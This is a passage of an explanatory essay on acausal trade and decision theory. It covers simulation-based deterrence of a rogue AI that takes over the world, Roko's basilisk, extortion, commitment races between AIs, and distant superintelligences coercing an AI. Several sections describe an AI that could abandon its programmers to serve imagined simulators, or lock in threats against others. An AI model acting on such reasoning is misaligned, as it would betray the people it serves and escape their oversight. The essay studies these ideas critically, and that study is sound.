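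But the AI may lose more than one planet. If leaving the Earth habitable slows its expansion into space, some galaxies will move permanently out of its reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the AI would lose about three galaxies for each year of delay, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi allows for a loss of up to one part in a hundred million, in case other civilisations are expanding towards the same space. The table gives the smallest compensation that would make up for each loss.

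| Chance that humans succeed | To cover one planet | To cover a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 planets | 1 part in 11 million of the reachable universe |
| 0.1% | 999 planets | 1 part in 100,000 |
| One in a million | About a million planets | 1% |

If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that successful humans would keep their side of the bargain, each amount doubles. The amounts are still small as long as human success is not extremely unlikely, an assumption that critics dispute.

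The main critic is Nate Soares, who posted *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* as So8res. The post argues against the hope that a misaligned AI following FDT or UDT would treat humans kindly. In a comment on it, which Matolcsi quotes, Soares argues that a person who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of success should not conclude that humans succeed in 20% of the branches of reality that start from here, because our uncertainty may be mostly about facts that are the same in every branch, such as how difficult it is to align an AI. If success would take 75 lucky events, each with even odds, only about one branch in 38 sextillion would succeed. Humans in the successful branches could then trade away everything they had without obtaining a single star for those in the branches that failed.

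Matolcsi replies that the relevant survivors don't have to share our recent past. A civilisation that split off from ours 200 years ago could make the same offer. A commenter also used Soares's own career as a counterexample. If Soares's existence reduces the risk of disaster by even one part in ten billion, and one chance event could have prevented his birth, then a single event can change the odds by far more than one part in 38 sextillion.

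Soares accepts that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could begin fifty years ago. He replies that the survivors in branches that split off so early would be less like us and would have many more lost populations to rescue. The people most like us would most want to save us, but almost none of them would survive.

Other friendly civilisations could contribute resources too. One commenter guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and thinks that even a thousandth would probably be enough to prevent the worst killing. Civilisations that succeeded at alignment could use some of their resources to help those that failed, as in an insurance scheme. Soares expects the premiums to be high because the failures would be correlated. If alignment is hard for humans, it is probably hard for similar species too.

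Soares also doubted that the survivors could direct their payments properly, because they might be unable to tell which civilisations had really fallen and might spend nearly everything on ones that had never existed. He withdrew this objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet on their dispute, conceding that the simulators could watch for a species in their own region that was about to release a rogue AI and use that species as their sample. But he added that they could then simply reveal themselves and buy the species from its AI. He therefore still regards the scheme as a complicated version of selling human minds to aliens. He expects the outcome to be weird rather than nice, because few of the possible buyers would be friendly to humanity.

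### Rival simulators

A misaligned AI that had conquered the universe could also make an offer, by simulating its younger self and letting the copies succeed when they ignored human wishes. A young AI would then have to judge whether it was more likely to be in a simulation run by humans or one run by such an AI. If humans rarely win, the victorious AI would have far more resources than humans for running simulations.

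Matolcsi answers that running the simulations takes few resources, but outbidding humans takes many. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that valued every planet equally would not give up ten planets to gain one. This is a good answer if the rival simulator and the young AI want different things. If they both want paperclips, the rival loses nothing by giving planets to the young AI, which will turn them into paperclips as the rival would have.

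Whether a victorious AI would run these simulations depends on its decision theory. Under CDT, it has no reason to try to influence a choice that its younger self has already made. Under UDT, it would have used the policy calculation from the start, and transfers between its copies don't change the total. An EDT agent is more of a problem, because if it resolves to run huge numbers of these simulations after it wins, the resolution is evidence that it is already in one of them and not in one run by humans. Nelson's 2007 list includes an AI of this kind. Matolcsi considers a similar plan by an AI that wants only to survive, and admits that he doesn't know how to reason about it.

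Other simulators might want something else. If a young AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation where it would get ten planets for sparing humanity, and a 20% chance that it is in one where it would get ten planets for destroying humanity, it should destroy humanity. Matolcsi thinks it unlikely that many other simulators would be as plausible as the successful descendants of people like us, because those descendants have an obvious interest in this moment of history. But a misaligned AI that grew out of the same history might be just as interested in it.

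### The minds inside the simulations

A convincing simulation of an AI takeover seems to need a simulated population. If the simulated people are conscious, a thousand simulations of eight billion people each would put eight trillion people through a takeover, and many might die. The scheme's two aims therefore conflict, because running more simulations would do more to sway an AI that counts them but would also multiply the suffering.

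Matolcsi proposes a rule that everyone the simulators create must eventually be glad to have existed. He would prefer to fill the simulations with volunteers from outside who play the parts of humans, or with beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing, though it is disputed whether such beings are possible. If neither option worked, he would give the simulated people an afterlife so good that even those who had suffered badly would be grateful for their lives. He acknowledges that some people don't believe an afterlife can make up for every harm.

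If humans refused to create conscious AIs in simulations, a conscious AI in the real world could conclude that it wasn't in a simulation and had nothing to gain by sparing anyone. So the scheme may require humans to create conscious AIs, deceive them about their whole world and test whether they spare people. Matolcsi believes the simulators would have duties even to an AI that failed the test.

Another problem with his rule is that a real AI might be permanently miserable but still want to go on existing. It could infer that no simulator who followed the rule would have created it, so its world must be real and it is free to kill everyone. Matolcsi would accept this danger rather than give up the rule.

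He faces a similar choice over AIs with repugnant goals, since giving ten planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with suffering would be an atrocity. He would try to negotiate a harmless substitute, but expects that some AIs would reject everything he was willing to give. An AI that could work out such a limit in advance would know when it had nothing to gain from cooperating.

Even if no one suffers, the scheme uses resources that humans could have spent on good lives. Matolcsi admits that a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare, should think it a bad deal to give up ten planets in one world to save one in another. His own reason for making the offer is that he doesn't want an AI to kill his friends and their children.

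### Whether anyone need act now

That motive may not last. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, Matolcsi's friends will be safe, and the people who must keep the bargain will no longer be afraid. He worries that his future self will decide the planets are better used for something else, so he wants to commit himself in advance.

One commenter replies that nothing anyone does today could bind a person after that transition. Another compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. The commenter doubts the comparison holds, because a rich person today soon runs out of useful things to buy and so barely misses a small sum, while a future utilitarian might find an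 equally good use for every planet.

The problem is worse if people follow CDT. A follower of CDT today has an ordinary reason to publish the offer, because a rogue AI on Earth may read it and spare her. But if humans succeed, a follower of CDT has no such reason to pay, since paying can't affect an AI in a world where humans failed. The AI can foresee this, as Ana could with her galaxy, so it should expect payment only from people with some other reason to pay, such as a wish to rescue others like themselves. But it doesn't need to be certain of payment, because successful humans can make up for its doubts by paying more.

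Almost everything else can wait for those humans and their AI, who would know far more than we do about what rogue AIs want, how many simulations to run and whether the simulated people would suffer. They could even reward simulated AIs in worlds where nobody had ever promised anything. Nelson's original message included a second promise, to ask the friendly AI which promise made in 2007 would have worked best and then act as if he had made that one. One commenter advises Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, since acausal trade may carry dangers, including blackmail, that nobody yet understands.

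Successors can do everything except leave evidence for a rogue AI that takes over before they exist. Matolcsi says he wrote his post mainly to provide this evidence, by showing that some people in a civilisation like ours sincerely want to keep their side of such a bargain. An AI that could model humans well might work this out without the post, but a young one might not. Publishing an offer takes very little effort, but he and Nelson have already done it, and another offer would add only slightly to the evidence.

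Another commenter argues that none of this should change what people work on. Successful humans could rescue others only with resources they controlled, so the scheme multiplies the value of success without offering another way to achieve it. Matolcsi largely agrees, and still wants people to try to prevent an AI takeover by ordinary means.

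## Threats from distant minds and policies of refusing them

Nelson wanted humans to deter a rogue AI by threatening simulated copies of it. A superintelligence could in principle use a similar method on humans, or on the AI they build. It would adopt a policy of harming anyone who didn't do what it wanted, and rely on its targets to predict this before they chose.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known argument of this kind appeared in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. A user called Roko suggested that a well-meaning superintelligence might commit itself to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary creature that kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument would supposedly put a person in danger. The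 Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* suggests that the argument has the following premises.

1. A superintelligence that cares about humans will want to have come into existence as early and as surely as possible.
2. Some people alive today could help to bring this about with their money or their work.
3. Some of those people can predict how the superintelligence will treat them.
4. They will help more if they predict that it will punish those who knew of the danger and held back.
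5. The superintelligence will carry out the punishment once it exists, even though it can no longer change what people did.
6. It will judge that the benefits of arriving earlier outweigh the harm to the people it punishes.

If all six are true, people who understand the argument must help or expect punishment. Roko concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence that would reason this way.

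Premise 5 fails if the superintelligence follows CDT, because punishing people for choices they have already made would use resources and achieve nothing, just as giving Ana her galaxy would. But a human who follows CDT would still have an ordinary causal reason to help if she believed that the AI would punish her for not helping, because her choice now would affect how it treated her later.

A superintelligence that follows EDT would also have no reason to punish people if it had records of what they did, since punishing them would give it no further evidence about their choices. It might have a reason if it cared about distant worlds whose history it didn't know, because it could treat its own decision to punish as evidence that people there had foreseen similar punishment and worked harder.

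An AI that follows updateless decision theory might carry out the punishment, because it could choose the policy that would have drawn the most help from people who foresaw it. But this only works if people can foresee the policy accurately. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to do that even if they tried. He added that an AI would much prefer that people believe in the punishment while it uses no resources to carry it out. Someone who vaguely imagines a future superintelligence can't tell whether it would punish her or would only like her to think so. She would give the same help either way, so the AI gains nothing by following through.

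A reader asked whether punishment might still be worthwhile if it made people even slightly more likely to help. It might, but only if their decision depended at least slightly on whether the AI would really punish them. A vague guess about the AI's intentions doesn't create that dependence.

Premise 4 fails for a person who refuses threats as a policy. Expecting punishment won't make her help more, so an AI that predicts her correctly has no reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky also rejects premise 6, because torture and blackmail violate common human values and an AI that used them would not be friendly. That objection doesn't cover misaligned AIs, which could make the same threat.

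*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a consensus on LessWrong that such threats don't work on people, but calls the reasons for it inconclusive. Nobody has formally proved under which of the newer decision theories an agent would give in to blackmail, but the objection that humans can't predict a superintelligence in enough detail is more secure because it doesn't depend on settling that question.

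### The ban that made the argument famous

Roko reported that the idea had given one person at Yudkowsky's research institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from the site for several years. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant of the idea might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

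The ban drew far more attention to the argument. LessWrong users couldn't explain on their own site what Roko had said or why they disagreed, so for several years the main source was RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. RationalWiki spread the assumption that LessWrong users believed Roko. In 2014, the magazine Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By 2018 it had appeared in a webcomic, a music video and a stage play.

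Rob Bensinger wrote in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that most commenters had promptly rejected the argument, and that websites describing it as a way to raise money for AI research never cited anyone who had used it that way. In the original discussion, one commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates instead of donations, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

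Bensinger considers the ban a mistake whether or not the idea was dangerous. In his view, Yudkowsky should not have rebuked Roko in public if he thought someone might repair the argument. If he did not think so, the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle dangerous information carefully.

### When a threat is worth making

An example from *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the case for refusing threats easier to see. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

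Let *q* be the chance that Bob pays, and suppose Alice always does what she threatens. She expects to gain

*q* × $1,000 − (1 − *q*) × $500,

which is positive only if *q* is more than one third. If she knows that Bob will refuse, threatening him costs her $500 and brings her nothing, so she should leave him alone.

Bob therefore benefits from a reputation for refusing only if Alice knows about it. Suppose that if he is someone who pays, she always threatens him and he loses $1,000. If he is someone who refuses, she threatens him only when she mistakes him for someone who pays, but he then loses $10,000. Refusing is the better policy only if she makes that mistake less than 10% of the time.

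Alice might also face many people and be unable to tell who would pay. Threatening them all loses her money if fewer than a third would pay, so the people who refuse protect the rest. If more than a third would, she threatens everyone, and the people who refuse suffer for it. She might press the button on someone she knew would refuse, as a warning to others. We couldn't see a distant mind carry out such a warning, though it might expect others to predict that it would.

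Yudkowsky has suggested a way to discourage unfair demands without refusing them every time. Suppose he and another person can split $10, he thinks $5 each is fair, and she threatens to leave them both with nothing unless she gets $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below five sixths, so she would expect slightly less than the $5 she would get from a fair split. He would expect about $3.33 when facing such a demand, less than the $4 he would get by giving in, but people who understand his policy have no reason to make the demand.

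Decision theories differ on whether it is rational to refuse a threat once it has arrived. If Bob follows CDT or EDT and refusing would bring him no later benefit, he should give in, though before the threat he would have been glad to commit himself to refusing. If he follows FDT, he might refuse, because Alice's decision to threaten him depended on her prediction of what he would do. But many philosophers do not accept FDT. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the editors rejected the paper.

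### Telling a threat from an offer

Someone who refuses every conditional proposal will also miss good trades, so she needs a way to tell threats from offers. By one test, a proposal is a threat if she would be better off being known to reject proposals of that kind, and an offer if she would be better off being known to accept them.

Under this test, whether a demand is a threat depends on what the person making it would do if he couldn't influence the other person. Suppose a child is in danger and a stranger demands $1,000 to help. His demand is a threat if he would have helped for nothing had he thought nobody would pay. If he cares nothing about the child and would otherwise walk away, the same demand is an offer of a service, however unpleasantly made.

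Elhauge (2016) gives a legal version of this idea in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, arguing that a threat to do something lawful is wrongly coercive only if the person making it would not have done the act had he been unable to threaten it. But this gives a blackmailer a reason to make himself enjoy harming people, because he could then truthfully say that he would have done the harm anyway and is offering not to.

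The philosopher Robert Nozick counted a proposal as a threat if it made the consequences of an action worse than they would be in the normal course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a worse offer.

Some philosophers therefore compare a proposal with a baseline of what people are morally entitled to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thinks several such baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue. The notes also discuss a hard case in which Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to stop for a fee. One account treats this as coercion, although Smith would only be giving up something he already does.

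We share no laws or customs with distant minds that could supply a baseline for telling threats from offers. Suppose a superintelligence will give a civilisation a star if it obeys and nothing if it doesn't. This is an offer if the civilisation would otherwise have got nothing, and a threat if it would otherwise have got the star. A civilisation that can't find out which is true doesn't know whether its policy of refusing threats applies.

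### Critch's case for common norms

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs that read each other's code, believes that careful reasoning about acausal trade reveals no powerful information hazards, meaning ideas that seriously endanger people who learn them. He thinks the frightening stories focus too much on a single hostile partner. They also assume that two civilisations must simulate each other simulating each other, and so on. Critch replies that each could instead write an argument about the other, using much less computation, as FairBot does when it looks for a proof.

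He argues that if many civilisations can reason about one another like this, we should not focus mainly on any single one. It would be more efficient to work out what most of them would value or tolerate, since many might then reward us at once. He compares this to moral philosophy and calls the resulting standards "acausal normalcy". He expects them to resemble familiar human norms, especially asking for consent before crossing a boundary such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Under such norms, aliens would need some form of consent before visiting Earth.

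The theorems show that agents can cooperate without communicating, but they don't rule out threats. An agent that can commit to keeping a promise could also commit to carrying out a threat, even if doing so would leave it worse off. Critch's confidence that nothing dangerous remains therefore depends on his further argument about what a large community of minds would accept.

One reader questioned that argument, asking why civilisations would settle on norms when they could work out their ultimate values and merge them into a single set of goals. Critch answered that they would first have to agree on how to merge, that some might exaggerate their preferences to get a larger share, and that they would need to respect one another's boundaries while reaching that agreement.

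The same reader suspected that most of the participants might be misaligned AIs that other civilisations had built by accident. Another expected aggressively expanding civilisations to dominate, because they would seize more resources and so have more to trade with. Someone else asked why powerful aliens would treat humans well when humans have so little to contribute. These objections are serious because even a norm that nearly every civilisation accepts may do little for us if the few that reject it control most of the resources.

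Critch does not think the norms are strong enough to make AI safe. He strongly suspects AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. He also agreed with a reader who thought the norms were unlikely to help humanity through its own transition to advanced AI.

### An AI that thinks it is in a simulation

A distant superintelligence might be able to influence an AI more easily than a person, because the AI could model it in more detail and might have goals that depend on who it thinks made it. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky considers an AI meant to do what its programmers really want. The AI must infer who they are, perhaps from who is causing the keystrokes it receives. If a distant superintelligence simulated enough AIs that couldn't tell themselves apart from this one, the AI might conclude that the superintelligence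 was the most likely cause of its keystrokes and try to serve it.

The damage would come from the AI's own reasoning, so no signal would have to reach Earth. Yudkowsky expects this to happen by default if the AI reasons about what is causing its experiences, believes that distant superintelligences care about what happens in our region and use a decision theory such as FDT, and has goals that a change in its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect. A distant superintelligence could find the simulations worthwhile if they gained it control over everything AIs like ours would otherwise use. It would prefer not to run them, as long as the AI still expected them.

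Bostrom's anthropic capture, in which an AI tries to please whoever may be simulating it, carries a similar risk. The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* classifies it as a way to control an AI. But while guessing at the simulators' wishes might lead a rogue AI to spare humans, it might also lead an AI that was serving humans to abandon them.

As with Nelson's deterrent, much depends on whether the AI counts copies. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a superintelligence is running a trillion copies of it. If the AI accepts the self-indication assumption, the large number of copies outweighs the small chance that they exist, and the AI should think the odds are about a million to one that it is simulated. If it rejects the assumption and believes there is only one world, it should put the chance that it is simulated at about one in a million.

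One critic accepts that an AI should take the copies into account if they outnumber unsimulated AIs, but doubts that the AI could know what to do about them. The AI on Earth can't receive instructions from a mind that has no causal contact with it. A copy can't receive instructions either, because it must have the same experiences as the original, or it could tell that it was a copy. And if a large enough world contains a superintelligence that wants one thing, it may contain others that run just as many copies and want the opposite.

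This reply is strong against fears of precise demands but weaker against a general guess, such as that most simulators would want more resources for common kinds of goals. The opposing demands also may not cancel exactly. A participant in a similar debate argued that a superintelligence that punishes disobedience is more likely than one that punishes obedience. An AI willing to act on tiny probabilities might then respond to a very small imbalance.

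A bad argument could mislead an AI even if no simulator existed, so Turchin tells benevolent AIs to ignore his message. Yudkowsky advises developers to keep most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all.

### Readers whom these ideas have distressed

People have also suffered from believing such arguments. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. Several people have told Critch that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of someone they knew, though he blames the way others have presented the subject. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger with a small following called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. She came to believe that hostile AIs would punish her if she kept trying to save the world, whereas Roko's AI would have punished people for not trying.

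A LessWrong moderator says that about once a month a new user writes to the site in fear of the basilisk or something similar. Others used to reply with reasons not to worry, but the user would often ask about a variation the reply hadn't covered. The moderator came to think that further explanation often makes the anxiety worse. He still gives the main argument, that making a specific deal with a superintelligence would require simulating it in great detail, which people don't do when they imagine a future AI.

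He also suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and something else interesting to think about, and he recommends a therapist or psychiatrist if the thoughts persist. He says he knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and live ordinary lives without fearing extortion. But he admits that he is guessing, because he has never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried.

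Some readers found this unsatisfying. One said that frightened people would resent being told to move on without an argument that settled the question. Another, who had worried for about ten months, read Critch's picture of a whole society of distant minds, which the moderator had recommended as reassuring, and found the idea somewhat more frightening.

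## Committing now or leaving the decision to successors

People alive today can leave bargaining with distant minds to their successors. If the arrival of superintelligence goes well, future humans and their AIs will have much longer to study the question and much more to offer. Finnveden argues that these successors will be better placed than we are because they will know far more about which values exist elsewhere. They will also be deciding what to do with the universe around them, which is when another civilisation's wishes start to matter in practice. He would leave them most questions about what humanity should eventually do, and looks for anything that urgently needs doing now.

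Delay doesn't necessarily weaken the bargain itself. A distant partner can't see when we decide. If it predicts anything, it predicts what we will finally do, so a decision our successors make in a thousand years could work as well as one we make this year.

A made-up example shows how much waiting can be worth. Suppose a developer could permanently set how her AI treats distant civilisations. She thinks her policy has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good by her own values, and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Committing now is worth 2 units on average. Successors who had learned whether the policy would do good or harm would adopt it only in the good case, so leaving the decision to them is worth 6. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that there will be successors able and willing to do this, waiting is still worth 3. She should commit now only if she puts that chance below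 one in three.

Her decision in this example holds no matter who comes to power. But only a person's successors could deliver most of what she could promise a distant civilisation, such as a share of the stars. If they never exist or they refuse, her promise fails too. Doubts about successors therefore favour acting early only when the act doesn't depend on their cooperation.

There are several reasons to doubt that we can safely leave the decision to our successors. An AI takeover could leave no successors who share our values, and nobody could reverse that. Successors who did survive might see no reason to keep a bargain once they were safe, and Matolcsi fears that his own future self might reason this way. They might also be more intelligent than we are but no wiser about this subject. People can check whether an AI writes working code, but if it estimates a 21.3% chance that some distant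 superintelligence reasons as it does, no test will show that the estimate is wrong. The first AIs that people trust with such questions will help shape the judgement of later ones, so an early mistake could persist.

### Agreements that need ignorance

Waiting would also rule out agreements that people can make only while they don't know how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner can insure her house against a lightning strike only before it happens. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the arrival of advanced AI. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has a 50% chance of being the one that gains a decisive advantage. The winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1.

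If both sides value each tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units. Agreeing to split the resources evenly would give each side 5,000. But a side that becomes nearly certain of winning has little reason to share. With these numbers, both sides prefer an even split to the gamble only while each has a chance of winning between about 8% and 92%.

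Forethought describes such deals as made behind a veil of ignorance, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Similarly, we don't know whether our descendants will be strong or weak compared with distant civilisations, or whether our values are common or rare. A policy under which strong civilisations help weak ones may appeal to us now but much less to descendants who learn that they are strong.

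The United States and China, however, could write a treaty and inspect each other's compliance. We and distant civilisations can't do either, so we can gain from shared ignorance only if their conduct is somehow linked to ours.

Early agreements can also be foolish. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people soon sold theirs for trivial sums. Forethought worries that people might trade away their claims on the future in the same way. It suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can stake, perhaps to 10%, and letting a future AI that the parties agree on cancel deals that were unwise given what people could have known when they made them. Agreements between states could also be set to expire, although whichever side had pulled ahead by then would demand better terms.

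This last difficulty affects any commitment that can be cancelled. If the winner can leave because it no longer likes the bargain, the bargain doesn't insure the loser. Forethought's cancellation rule is meant to avoid this by allowing cancellation for bad reasoning but not for bad luck. The rule would be hard to apply to a promise about distant minds, because people don't yet agree on what counts as good reasoning about them.

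### Binding oneself before learning one's position

UDT provides the clearest case for committing early. Suppose humanity is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. A strong humanity would lose 1 unit by helping a weak civilisation, and a weak humanity would gain 10 units from a strong civilisation's help. If strong civilisations would help us when we were weak only if we would help others when we were strong, a policy of helping would gain us 4.5 units on average (half of 10 minus half of 1).

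Once humanity learns that it is strong, helping means giving up 1 unit, and the case where it is weak no longer enters the calculation. A CDT agent will then refuse to help, and so will an EDT agent if its choice is no longer evidence of any benefit to its values. A UDT agent will still help, because it follows the policy that looked best beforehand. An EDT agent that can commit itself to helping therefore has a reason to do so before it learns whether it is strong.

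An agent can learn something that changes its mind just by reasoning. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor could use the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is even. Anyone who hadn't worked out the digit would have the same reason to commit to paying as they would with a coin. Similarly, a civilisation might discover how common its values are by thinking about how minds evolve.

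But this argument for haste is weaker than it first appears. Successors who follow UDT can reason from an earlier state of ignorance even if nobody has bound them to do so. Binding would make a difference to successors who reason only from what they know, but a person today has no reliable way to bind them. She would also be basing the policy on today's beliefs about other civilisations, which may be badly wrong.

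A CDT agent also has reason to bind itself, but to fewer bargains. In Newcomb's problem, it gains by becoming a one-boxer before the predictor examines it, but if the predictor has already made her forecast, the change achieves nothing and the agent should still plan to take both boxes. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would therefore commit to honouring only those bargains that relied on predictions made after the rewrite, because the rewrite could still affect those predictions.

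DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, stresses that an agent can make such commitments without giving up CDT. He uses this to argue against the claim that agents with rival decision theories would systematically grow richer than CDT agents. A CDT agent that expects to deal with predictors on Earth should commit before they examine it, but distant minds give it no such reason to hurry.

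People disagree about whether a superintelligence that started with CDT would later abandon it. In one online debate, a participant argued that an AI which took the many branches of quantum physics seriously would come to care about bargains across all of them. Another replied that understanding a decision theory is different from adopting it, and that CDT gives an agent no reason to extend its policy to predictions already made. If the second participant is right, successors who start with CDT may never make the bargains we leave to them, however much they learn.

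### Races to commit first

Early commitment is also dangerous because other agents may be trying to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even when someone else has maliciously created those consequences. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Each can therefore gain by committing before the others do.

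The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Suppose two AIs meet and play a version of this game with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the first AI's payoff.

| | Second AI yields | Second AI insists |
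|---|---|---|
| First AI yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First AI insists | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each AI can commit to insisting, but it must decide before it learns whether the other has committed. An AI that hasn't committed will yield. Let *q* be the chance that the other has committed. Committing is worth 5 × (1 − *q*), since the AI gets 5 if the other is uncommitted and nothing if they collide. Staying uncommitted is worth 3 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*. Committing is therefore better only if

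5 × (1 − *q*) > 3 × (1 − *q*) + *q*,

which is true when *q* is less than two thirds. At *q* = 50%, committing is worth 2.5 and staying uncommitted is worth 2. At *q* = 80%, committing is worth 1 and staying uncommitted is worth 1.4.

If both AIs reason like this and choose independently, the situation is stable when each commits with a probability of two thirds. Each then expects a payoff of about 1.67, and they collide four times in nine. If neither could commit, each would get 3.

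A correlation between the two choices can remove the temptation to commit. Suppose an AI that follows EDT thinks there is a 60% chance that the other AI has committed if it commits itself, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Committing is then worth 2 and staying uncommitted is worth 2.2, so it should hold back. Finnveden suggests that ECL might similarly discourage premature commitments, because they may improve one party's position but risk making everyone worse off. This reasoning only applies if the AIs see their choices as correlated, so an AI that thought its rival reasoned very differently would still want to commit.

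Kokotajlo explains that an agent in such a race gives in to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. An agent can therefore come first, regardless of clock time and without exchanging any signals with a distant rival, by settling its policy before working out what the rival will do. This rewards agents for thinking less before they commit, although they would do better as a group if they all thought for longer.

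Agents can end up fighting even if they aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One thinks asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the AIs meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a simpler failure in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing that the other has done the same.

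One objection is that a superintelligence would be too clever to make such a mistake. Kokotajlo replies that it might make the commitment while still immature, because waiting to become wiser would let others commit first. Another objection is that humans seldom carry out devastating threats or fight destructive wars over them. He answers that an AI could bind itself by altering its code, which humans can't do, and that some AIs might be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against.

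DiGiovanni isn't certain that the problem is large. He expects that intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident, because AIs with unusual values or beliefs might still find aggressive demands worth the risk. Neither of them has evidence from AIs able to make commitments of this kind, so the two-thirds threshold shows how a race could start but not how likely one is.

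### Staying open after committing

Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit himself. An AI might be able to commit itself. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an AI should do if, after committing, it thinks of a possibility that would have changed its mind.

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. She loses nothing if the predictor swerves, 1 if she swerves herself and 10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if he foresees that she would never swerve, so Alice plans to keep going whatever happens. But the predictor keeps going. Alice then considers for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

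A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan and crashes if the predictor is crazy. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them. Her expected loss from never backing down would have been 10 times that probability. A policy of swerving loses 1, because ordinary predictors foresee it and keep going. She should therefore swerve if the probability is above 10%. If she thinks it should have been 50%, her original plan had an expected loss of 5.

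This openness lets others exploit Alice. An ordinary predictor who knows how she thinks can keep going to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve and lose 1 when she could have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both follow the policy that was best from the start and make itself impossible to exploit in this way. They prefer following that policy, even though others will sometimes exploit the agent.

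Openness to new ideas would help an AI that had overlooked something, such as a rival notion of fairness, but DiGiovanni points out that it doesn't end the race. Two open-minded AIs could still avoid letting their demands depend on each other's, because an AI that adjusts its demand to its rival's gives the rival a reason to ask for more. They would then again be playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

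The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to develop cooperative commitments before aggressive ones become easy. It is working on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs might agree to make any conflict less destructive while bargaining as if it would be as bad as before.

It is essential that each AI also promises to bargain as it would have without the agreement. If the payoff from a collision in the table rose from 0 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, committing would be worthwhile whenever *q* was below 80%, so the AIs would have more reason to insist. But each would have to convince the other that it was keeping this promise, which DiGiovanni thinks may be harder to verify than an ordinary one.

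Another proposal would keep every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party could confirm or withdraw its own in light of what the others had done. This would give the two AIs that each demanded 60% a chance to withdraw their demands, but it could also start a new race to confirm first.

### The danger of learning too early

An agent in such a race may be better off not knowing what its rival has done, because it may give in if it learns of a commitment. An EDT agent also loses its evidential influence over whatever it finds out. Finnveden therefore lists learning too much, too early, among the ways people could do irreversible harm in the near future.

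In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent need not fear information, because an updateless agent can learn anything safely by responding as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepts this but says that the agent must still decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on. Others may exploit it if its actions depend on too many facts, but it may respond badly to the situations it meets if they depend on too few. AIs that start with different beliefs will make this choice differently and may then come into conflict.

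Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A more capable AI finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, since each side gets better at cooperating and also at taking a little more for itself. Cooperation may improve faster, but that would need a separate argument.

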